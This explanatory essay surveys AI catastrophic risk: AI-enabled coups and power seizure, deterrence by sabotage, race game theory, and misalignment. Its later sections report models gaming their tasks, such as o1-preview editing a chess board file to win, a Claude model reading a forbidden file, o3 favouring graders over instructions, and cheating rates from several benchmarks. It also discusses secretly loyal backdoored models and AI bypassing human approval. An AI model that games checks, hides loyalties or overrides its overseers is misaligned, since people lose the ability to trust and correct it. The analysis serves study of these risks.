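Amodei supports compulsory screening in addition to safeguards on AI. He also favours better detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and faster vaccines. These would reduce deaths after an attack had begun, but he expects less from them because a disease spreads on its own, while a government has to organise tests and treatment for millions of people.

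## How a government or company could use AI to seize lasting power

A government or company would need a "decisive strategic advantage" to hold power over the whole world. Bostrom used this term in his 2014 book for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He thought the result could be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

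This definition makes it hard to tell whether a particular weapon would be enough. The blogger pimpale suggests a more practical test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Whoever has the advantage must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. A disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but not a democracy, because no democratic government would use it. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had usable atomic weapons, some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but the plan never got beyond a strategy exercise.

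### From a short lead to a large one

The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects the arguments that even a lead this small could be enough to conquer the world, a view it calls the dominance doctrine. The doctrine's central claim is that AI will at some point do most AI research. Progress would then speed up, and a lead of the same number of months would be a much larger advantage.

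If capability doubles every *d* months, and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

ratio = 2^(*L*/*d*)

With a six-month lead, the leader's AI is twice as capable as the rival's if capability doubles every six months, 4 times as capable if it doubles every three, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

If progress later slows until a doubling takes a year, the same six-month lead soon amounts to a factor of only 1.4. The leader would have to use its advantage before the spurt ended, or use it to stop the rival from catching up. According to pimpale, current methods would take months or years to get from human level to strong superintelligence, so several projects might go through the spurt at once.

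The ratio also doesn't measure relative military power. "Capability" here might mean the amount of research a system can do, and a state whose AI does 64 times as much research as its rival's still has the same factories as before. That research may also produce far fewer than 64 times as many discoveries. But a small advantage can sometimes be enough, because some tasks, such as breaking a code, either succeed or fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. They suggest that a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

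A leader can also lose its advantage through theft or copying. On a five-level scale of computer security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Stealing a model's weights would wipe out most of the lead at once if the thief had the chips and skill to use them, and distillation can recover part of it without any theft. But a stolen model starts falling behind immediately. If capability doubles every month, it is behind by a factor of 8 after three months, so a spy would have to keep stealing newer versions. The leader could also use its AI to improve its own security.

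Predictions of runaway leads have a poor record so far. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still competing closely. This is evidence against the prediction, but it doesn't test whether a developer could pull away once AI takes over AI research, which has not happened yet.

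### Drones, surveillance, propaganda and advice

One of the four uses of AI that Amodei particularly fears is an army of autonomous weapons. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by AI and all coordinated across the world by a more powerful AI. Such a force might defeat any army and could also follow every citizen around. He accepts that drones have legitimate uses, since they have been vital to Ukraine's defence.

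Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is more sceptical of such "wonder-weapons" in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the university's Perry World House. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an AI-run army would need constant resupply. If it has a million drones, loses 20,000 a day and builds 5,000, it will have none left after 67 days. AI might reduce the losses or speed up the factories, but new factories take time to build. This objection is convincing for a war between two strong armies, but much less so for repression at home, because protesters don't have jammers or air defences.

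Surveillance requires less hardware. Amodei thinks powerful AI could break into most computer systems, read all the communications on them, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Such a list could be useful to a dictator even if it contained many mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of 100 million adults oppose the regime, and the AI classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It would find 950,000 opponents and wrongly accuse 4.95 million loyal citizens. The dictator might not care about the false accusations, and fear of them could even make people more obedient.

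Amodei also expects that an AI companion that had known someone for years could "essentially" brainwash many people into any ideology. Weisiger replies that no message would make citizens or soldiers act against their core interests, and that people who suspect AI propaganda may become more hostile to whoever is behind it. Both are speculating about systems that do not exist yet. Weisiger's argument applies best to a foreign conqueror, whom people already distrust, and less well to a government that has controlled what its citizens have read since childhood.

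The last use is strategic advice, from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck". Weisiger points out that intelligence helps less against an opponent who is deliberately unpredictable. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random will, on average, win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third, however intelligent the opponent. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have ended with the attacking army surrounded. An AI might have found the best gamble available, but it could not have removed the risk. Real generals, however, are much more predictable than dice, and a good adviser would exploit that over hundreds of decisions.

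### Coups with few accomplices

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to seize power partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the people whose cooperation is needed to seize power.

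A plot to seize power is harder to carry out if it needs many people, because any of them might refuse and raise the alarm. To take invented numbers, if a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90 per cent. Real people influence each other, so a large plot would have a somewhat better chance than this calculation gives, but still a far smaller one than a plot of ten.

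Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. First, leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them rather than to the law. A head of state could do this legally, one department at a time. Second, someone at an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it passes every test and serves the public normally until it can help with a coup. The model could pass the loyalty on to any successors it designed, and an army that bought the model would get the loyalty too. Third, a few people at a company or in a government could have sole use of a model much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

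Each of these methods has a weakness. Replacing an army takes years, during which the soldiers can see what is happening. A secret loyalty has to go undetected by people looking for it, possibly with the help of other AI models. Sole access works only while the lead lasts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems. Amodei, who has a similar worry about too few "fingers on the button", suggests that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee autonomous weapons directly.

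Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most likely to misuse AI in this way, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He puts democracies with advanced AI second, autocracies that merely host large data centres third, and AI companies, by implication including his own, fourth. A company has the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but lacks the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. His ranking fits his company's interests, since he also wants the United States to stop selling chips to China. But there is some reason to rank democracies higher, because someone plotting a coup inside a leading AI power would need a lead only over the rest of his own government, not over foreign countries.

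### New weapons and nuclear deterrence

Nobody can rule the world while a rival can destroy their cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, therefore distinguishes two kinds of AI-designed "superweapon". One kind, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly disables a country's infrastructure, would bring great advantages but leave nuclear deterrence in place. The other kind would also defeat deterrence and give its owner a "strategic monopoly". *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, similarly considers a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

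According to pimpale, nuclear deterrence depends on three conditions. A country's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough weapons must survive to carry it out, and the retaliation must do harm that the attacker cares about. An attacker has to break only one. Amodei suggests that AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Hendrycks and colleagues mention sensors that reveal every submarine and mobile launcher, and missile defences good enough to stop any remaining missiles.

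The political scientist James Fearon argues that none of this is likely to work. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he writes that mutual vulnerability is extremely hard to escape because every attempt would prompt the other side to counter it. Even a state without AGI would have many options, such as smuggling weapons into the attacker's cities in advance. If he is right, being first to AGI would not bring the sudden military advantage that people use to justify a race.

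The arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 500 warheads and each has a 1 per cent chance of surviving an attack and reaching a city. If these chances are independent, the probability that none gets through is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. Even if each has only a 0.1 per cent chance, the attacker has a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one city, a risk that a rational government would hardly accept.

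But the chances might not be independent. If an AI could block the launch order, or corrupt software that all the missiles share, all 500 might fail together. Weisiger doubts that hacking could go that far, because no AI has a reliable way into a computer that isn't connected to anything. Fearon's smuggled weapons are a better answer, since they don't have to share any system with the missiles, though a world where states hid bombs in each other's cities would be much more dangerous than this one.

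Amodei also replies that a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. This is a gap in the deterrence argument, but such a slow takeover would also give the victims more time to notice and to build AI of their own. Amodei agrees that defenders would need comparable AI, but warns that a balance of power between states might not help their citizens. The world could divide into several autocracies, each too strong for the others to defeat or for its own people to overthrow.

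The winner of a war would still have to control the defeated country. Weisiger observes that the United States failed to impose the government it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq, and that military weakness was not the reason. AI would reduce some of the pressures that end occupations, such as soldiers' deaths, and would make resistance easier to find. It is less clear that AI would make people accept the new government, or that a conqueror with enough drones would need their acceptance.

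### Why the prospect alone could cause a war

Even if no one can gain a decisive advantage, governments may act on the belief that someone is about to. A state that expects to be at a rival's mercy next year has a reason to attack before then. The rival cannot easily remove that reason by promising to behave well, because nothing would force it to keep the promise.

As a rough model, an attack looks worthwhile to a government if *p* × *q* × *V* is greater than its expected losses from attacking, where *p* is the chance that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive advantage, *q* is the chance that the attack prevents this, and *V* is how bad that advantage would be. If *V* is 100, *p* is 5 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent, the attack looks worthwhile if the expected losses are below 2.5. If spies report an intelligence explosion and the government raises its estimate of *p* to 60 per cent,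 that limit rises to 30, even though the weapons are the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents for this way of thinking. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack took place.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres to prevent what looks like harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take that risk again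 if a rival's AI was clearly in an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

The three dangers in their title are war, a state starting a race and losing it, and the winner losing control of what it has built. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety work and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this risk with that of the first atomic test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In a race for superintelligence, officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. If two states each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19 per cent.

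A policy that reduces one of these dangers can easily increase another. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND made this point in a 2025 paper that lists five hard problems AGI would create for national security:

- wonder weapons
- systemic shifts in the balance of power
- non-experts who become able to make weapons of mass destruction
- artificial entities with agency of their own
- instability between states

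A crash programme like the Manhattan Project might help the United States get any wonder weapon first, but Mitre warns that it could also provoke China into racing. A moratorium would help with AI that escapes control, but could let another country get ahead. He wants a strategy that does not neglect four of the problems to solve the fifth. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, his colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the country resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

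### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the fear of a rival's superintelligence to keep the peace. They argue that any state seeking a monopoly through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that knowing this will deter it from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The threats escalate in stages, starting with a state spying on a rival's AI developers. The state may then secretly degrade their training runs, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The next stages are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be fairly easy because the most advanced AI needs enormous buildings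 full of chips, which cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual, and a rival could sabotage the construction.

To keep the arrangement stable, they want each state to know in advance what the others will do at each stage. They suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people, and allowing inspections, so that no state bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots. AI inspectors might be able to report whether a site was breaking the rules without revealing its secrets.

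A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM has to act before the dangerous system exists, so it has to judge how close a rival is and may be wrong. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the case for such threats into premises. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If Chinese leaders don't believe that, they have little reason to make the threat.

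Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer several other critics:

| Critics | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney | Retaliation is unreliable, and victims may not know who sabotaged them | MAIM works by prevention, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit |
| David Abecassis | AI research could take off within days or weeks, too fast for a response | Most forecasts say months to years, and states could agree on earlier limits |
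| Iskander Rehman and colleagues | Halting a project costs a state about as much as having it sabotaged, so the threat may not deter | Threats would still slow the project, make it spend on defences and reveal its intentions |
| Jason Ross Arnold | States can't see each other's progress well, and sudden jumps could surprise them | This is true of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM |

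The last reply is fair up to a point, but it implies that MAIM has the same problem. A state that cannot see a rival's project clearly will sabotage it too early or too late. The reply to Rehman and colleagues is weaker. If sabotage would leave a project's owner no worse off than stopping, the owner may as well continue and hope the project succeeds. The threat deters only if the most severe steps of escalation are credible, and those steps risk war.

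Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. But in late 2026 the human share of the work appears to be shrinking gradually, judging by METR's estimate that AI already speeds up one company's research. An outside spy would struggle to tell when that share reached zero. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact limits. The United States has said that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. But a small change in who writes the code is much harder to notice than a blackout.

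Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM could only delay superintelligence. Algorithms and chips would keep improving even if a data centre were destroyed, and at some point a project may no longer need a data centre large enough for a rival to target. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff is temporary and hope that states will use the time to agree on inspections. If they did, a delay of a few years could be very valuable.

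### When a pause is in a state's interest

The usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent it with payoffs of 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because winning may not bring domination. With these numbers, racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races (1 against 0). Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

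Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have a more detailed model. Two states each choose to race or to pause for safety. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, which harms both sides equally. Let *C* be the cost of that disaster, measured so that a safe win is worth 1. A state prefers to pause when its rival pauses if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*r*/(1 − *s*) − 1

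and prefers to pause even when its rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*r*/(1 − *s*) − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 (winner takes all), *r* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *s* is 0.85, the chance that a racer's win is safe. *B* is the benefit of racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. For two equally matched states, the formulas give these minimum values of *C*:

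| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause even without an agreement. Between those values, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, so diplomacy can decide the outcome. Human extinction would presumably be far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so a government that took the 15 per cent seriously would pause.

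When one state is well ahead, it may pause while a less careful rival tries to overtake it. In the conditions of the first row, a leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning an even contest pauses at any cost above about 1.4, but the state behind keeps racing until the cost reaches 3.6.

The model makes a moratorium look better by assuming that one side still safely wins after a mutual pause, so neither state gives up superintelligence by pausing. A ban with no end date would look much less attractive. The model also takes the harm from a disaster as given, but real governments disagree about it. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing expert statements, polls, and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has since made "global AI dominance" its aim and shown little concern about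 alignment.

States would also have to check that the other side had paused. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of Perry World House's collection, thinks this is possible for the most advanced systems, because only a few companies make the necessary chips and large data centres are hard to hide. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. He suggests, among other things, that each state account for how it uses most of its computing power, until the unexplained remainder is too small to matter. Rendall and colleagues expect such controls to weaken in the long run, as better algorithms make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware.

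### How governments treat AI models now

Governments already treat advanced AI as a strategic good. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues note that his administration has nonetheless repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

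In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department applied export controls to the models themselves, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced ones. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) and sees the voluntary framework as having become a licensing system in practice. The Pentagon has separately been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

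It is less clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race was created almost entirely by people and companies linked to the United States. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. China would also find it hard to ignore a government withdrawing its own companies' models on national security grounds.

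The June action is also relevant to the fear that an AI company might seize power. Anthropic had some of the most capable models in the world but could not keep them on the market when the government objected. The state is clearly the stronger party for now, which makes a corporate takeover less likely. But this should not reassure anyone who worries about a coup from inside the government, because officials who can withdraw a model from everyone else may be able to keep it for themselves.

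## How a system built with good intent could cause catastrophe

In the misalignment scenario, a well-meaning team may have made either of two mistakes, which are easy to confuse.

Specification gaming happens when a system meets its stated target in a way its designers didn't want, because the target leaves out something they care about. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, describes a program meant to complete a boat race in a video game. It could score by collecting power-ups, so it sped in circles collecting them instead of finishing. In language models, this is usually called "reward hacking", which the American standards agency NIST describes as converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward.

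Goal misgeneralisation happens when the target is right but the system learns a different goal that fits the training examples equally well. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of a video-game level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program usually ignored it and ran to the end. Similarly, according to Rogero, models that Zech and colleagues trained to identify pneumonia from chest scans had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia cases, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but the target was correct diagnosis, so goal misgeneralisation seems a better description, as far as a program that reads scans has goals.

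In specification gaming, the bad behaviour scores well on the stated target, as driving the boat in circles does. In goal misgeneralisation it doesn't, as with running past the coin. Designers can therefore look for specification gaming among suspiciously high scores, but goal misgeneralisation may not show until circumstances change. For a superintelligence, the most important change would be gaining real power, which is hard to include safely in training.

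### Why more ability can make things worse

The designers in the Future of Life Institute's geoengineering example might want a cooler planet with its harvests and wildlife intact, but tell the system only to maximise cooling. Cooling is then a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. The scores below are invented.

| Plan | Proxy score (cooling) | True value to people |
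|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Plan 3 | 10 | −50 |

A weak search finds only plans 1 and 2 and chooses plan 2, which really is the better of the two. A strong search also finds plan 3 and chooses it because its proxy score is 10 rather than 8, but the true value falls from 7 to −50. Both searches have the same goal. The problem is hard to catch because, among the plans the weak system could find, more cooling went with more true value, so a careful team that checked would have concluded that the target was fine.

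If the system scored plans by their true value, the strong search would also choose plan 2. More ability therefore does damage only when the target is wrong and a plan like plan 3 exists. The table assumes that such a plan exists.

### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an incomplete goal always leads to a result like plan 3. It compares designers to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too. In the paper's model, a person wants more of each of *L* features of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. Resources are limited, so at some point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another.

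Their example is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), variety (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*), and the true value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² cannot exceed 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise *A* + *B*. Suppose it starts with plenty of variety and well-being, and that no feature can fall below zero:

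| Stage | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | Proxy (*A* + *B*) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A system that maximizes revenue and engagement as a proxy for what people value helps them at first, because both start too low. Then the benefit to people peaks while the proxy keeps rising, so the system keeps increasing it and leaves people worse off than when it started.

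The loss here is small only because variety and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers features that can fall much further. Name any level of true value, however bad. If an omitted feature can fall far enough, a robot that pursues its incomplete goal to the limit will push the world below that level. This holds whichever features the designers chose to mention and however the robot searches, provided that

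the set of states *s* with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact for every *u*

where *U*(*s*) is the state's value to the person and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 means that resources allow it. Compactness means, loosely, that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. That is typical of cases where each feature brings diminishing returns or gets more expensive to increase.

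The result depends heavily on its other assumptions. It assumes that the goal never changes, that the robot never stops pursuing it, and that reducing an omitted feature always frees up resources for the others. In a real company, users in a miserable community might leave, which would reduce revenue and give the system a reason to look after them. And developers of language models stop training, look at the result and change the scoring, rather than letting a system push up one fixed score for ever.

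Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changes like these can help. If the robot leaves every omitted feature exactly as it was, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. However, it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a long list of things nobody has written down. The person can instead keep updating the goal to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and lets people change its goal. The speed condition is the most worrying for superintelligence, because much of its expected power comes from being faster than people.

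### Smiles and paperclips

In his 2014 book, Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI satisfying the wording of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who wrote it. In his example, a superintelligence told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers ask it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Each correction rules out one bad solution but leaves others that the programmers haven't thought of.

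A mild version of this happened in a Palisade Research study, reported by TIME in February 2025, in which models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. In a losing position, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded where the pieces were, and Stockfish resigned.

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which would use up the Earth and much of space to make paperclips, illustrates the danger of pursuing a goal on a vast scale more than the danger of wording it badly. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, its goal covers one feature of the world and omits everything else.

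Bostrom argues that asking for a million paperclips and no more may not help, because the AI could never be completely certain that it had reached its goal. If there is one chance in a million that it has miscounted, a recount that reduces this to one in ten million is still an improvement. An AI with no other goal has no reason to leave the electricity for anyone else. Many other goals would also give a system reasons to gather resources. Making the AI stop once it is, say, 99 per cent sure would be a better fix, but it might still choose a destructive way of becoming that sure, since the goal doesn't rule that out.

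These stories show how much an ordinary request leaves unsaid, but they are weak predictions because, as Amodei objects, real models may not be so single-minded.

### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thinks the mistake is to give machines fixed goals at all. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from human behaviour.

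Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that people would value the result of a plan at 10 and a 10 per cent chance that they would value it at −50. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it asks first, and people approve the plan only when it is good, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it asks even though it expects the plan to be worthwhile.

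The machine's incentive to ask people before acting weakens as it becomes more confident, because people make mistakes. If a good plan is worth 10, the machine is 99 per cent sure its plan is good, and people wrongly reject one good plan in ten, asking is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.9, while going ahead is worth 9.4. By its own estimate, the machine then does better to ignore them. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but a machine with a faulty picture of human preferences could be just as confident.

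Russell's proposal would probably prevent most of Bostrom's disasters, and it fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's finding that people should keep correcting the goal. It also has to deal with people who want incompatible things, and with behaviour that is a poor guide to what someone prefers. A more basic difficulty for today's models is that nobody can write "satisfy human preferences, and remain uncertain about them" into a language model. Developers would have to train it in, and training could produce a goal that only looks the same, such as pleasing whoever is checking.

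### "It would know what we meant"

A common objection to all these stories is that a superintelligence would be far too clever to think that anyone wanted electrodes in their brain. Bostrom agrees that it might understand this perfectly well, but argues that its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It follows from the orthogonality thesis that knowing what they meant gives it no reason to comply, just as a con artist can understand what a victim wants without wanting to help.

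There is now some evidence of this gap in real models. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus that had failed seven times to design a protein. It found a file of another agent's designs and wrote that looking at or copying them would be wrong, but read the file in its next action.

Telling a model what is wanted doesn't always stop it from cheating. Rogero reproduces METR's results from 2025 on a task where the model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts. When METR added "Please do not cheat", the rate was still 80 per cent. It was 95 per cent when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70 per cent with the most effective instruction.

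A stronger objection is that Bostrom's answer assumes somebody typed in a goal and the machine took it literally. Language models learn what people mean from human writing, and developers then reward them for acting on it. Training therefore shapes both understanding and motivation, and it usually succeeds. For example, a current chatbot asked for the fastest way to the airport will give a sensible answer.

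Developers can also greatly reduce particular kinds of bad behaviour. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and Apollo Research taught two models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. The share of tests in which the models deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

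The economics blogger Nicholas Decker concludes that alignment will happen by default, much as aviation became safe as engineers fixed one cause of crashes after another. The Astral Codex Ten post *Nicholas Decker In Hell* replies with a thought experiment. Decker falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons make him do their clerical work and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength, confident that he has learned to serve them.

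The story shows that good behaviour under supervision can come from a goal that supervision did not change. But Decker had a life and wishes of his own before the demons got hold of him, whereas training creates whatever goals a model has. The analogy is most convincing if training tends to produce a desire to pass inspection. Rogero reports some evidence that it does. When OpenAI and Apollo tested o3 on conflicts between human instructions and the grader's preferences, the model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. The aviation comparison also relies on everyone who isn't on the plane being able to survive a crash.

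### How often agents cheat

Several groups have started to measure how often agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat, which helps because the argument now depends on how reliably models do what people intend.

The newest figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents in 25 scenarios exploit a loophole to score well without completing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the highest rates as 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its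 public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

*CheatBench* (2026), a harsher test from the Center for AI Safety, covers ten kinds of task, from mathematical research to professional knowledge work, and plants a shortcut in each, such as a file that leads to a finished answer. The instructions don't forbid the shortcut, so the agent has to realise that using it would defeat the purpose of the task. The overall cheating rate weights all ten categories equally, which can hide big differences between them. Infobae notes that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 5 per cent of the time on some game tasks and 100 per cent on knowledge work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives newer figures, with Claude Opus 5.5 well ahead of the rest.

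Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its hacking tests, which have explicit rules. All five models it tested tried to cheat, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking systems outside the target. An older set of 13 models did better in Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents opportunities to skip checks or tamper with the functions that evaluate them.

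| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| AISI hacking tests | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| *CheatBench*, September 2026 | 48.2% (OpenAI's Astra) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) |
| *CheatBench*, newer figures | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

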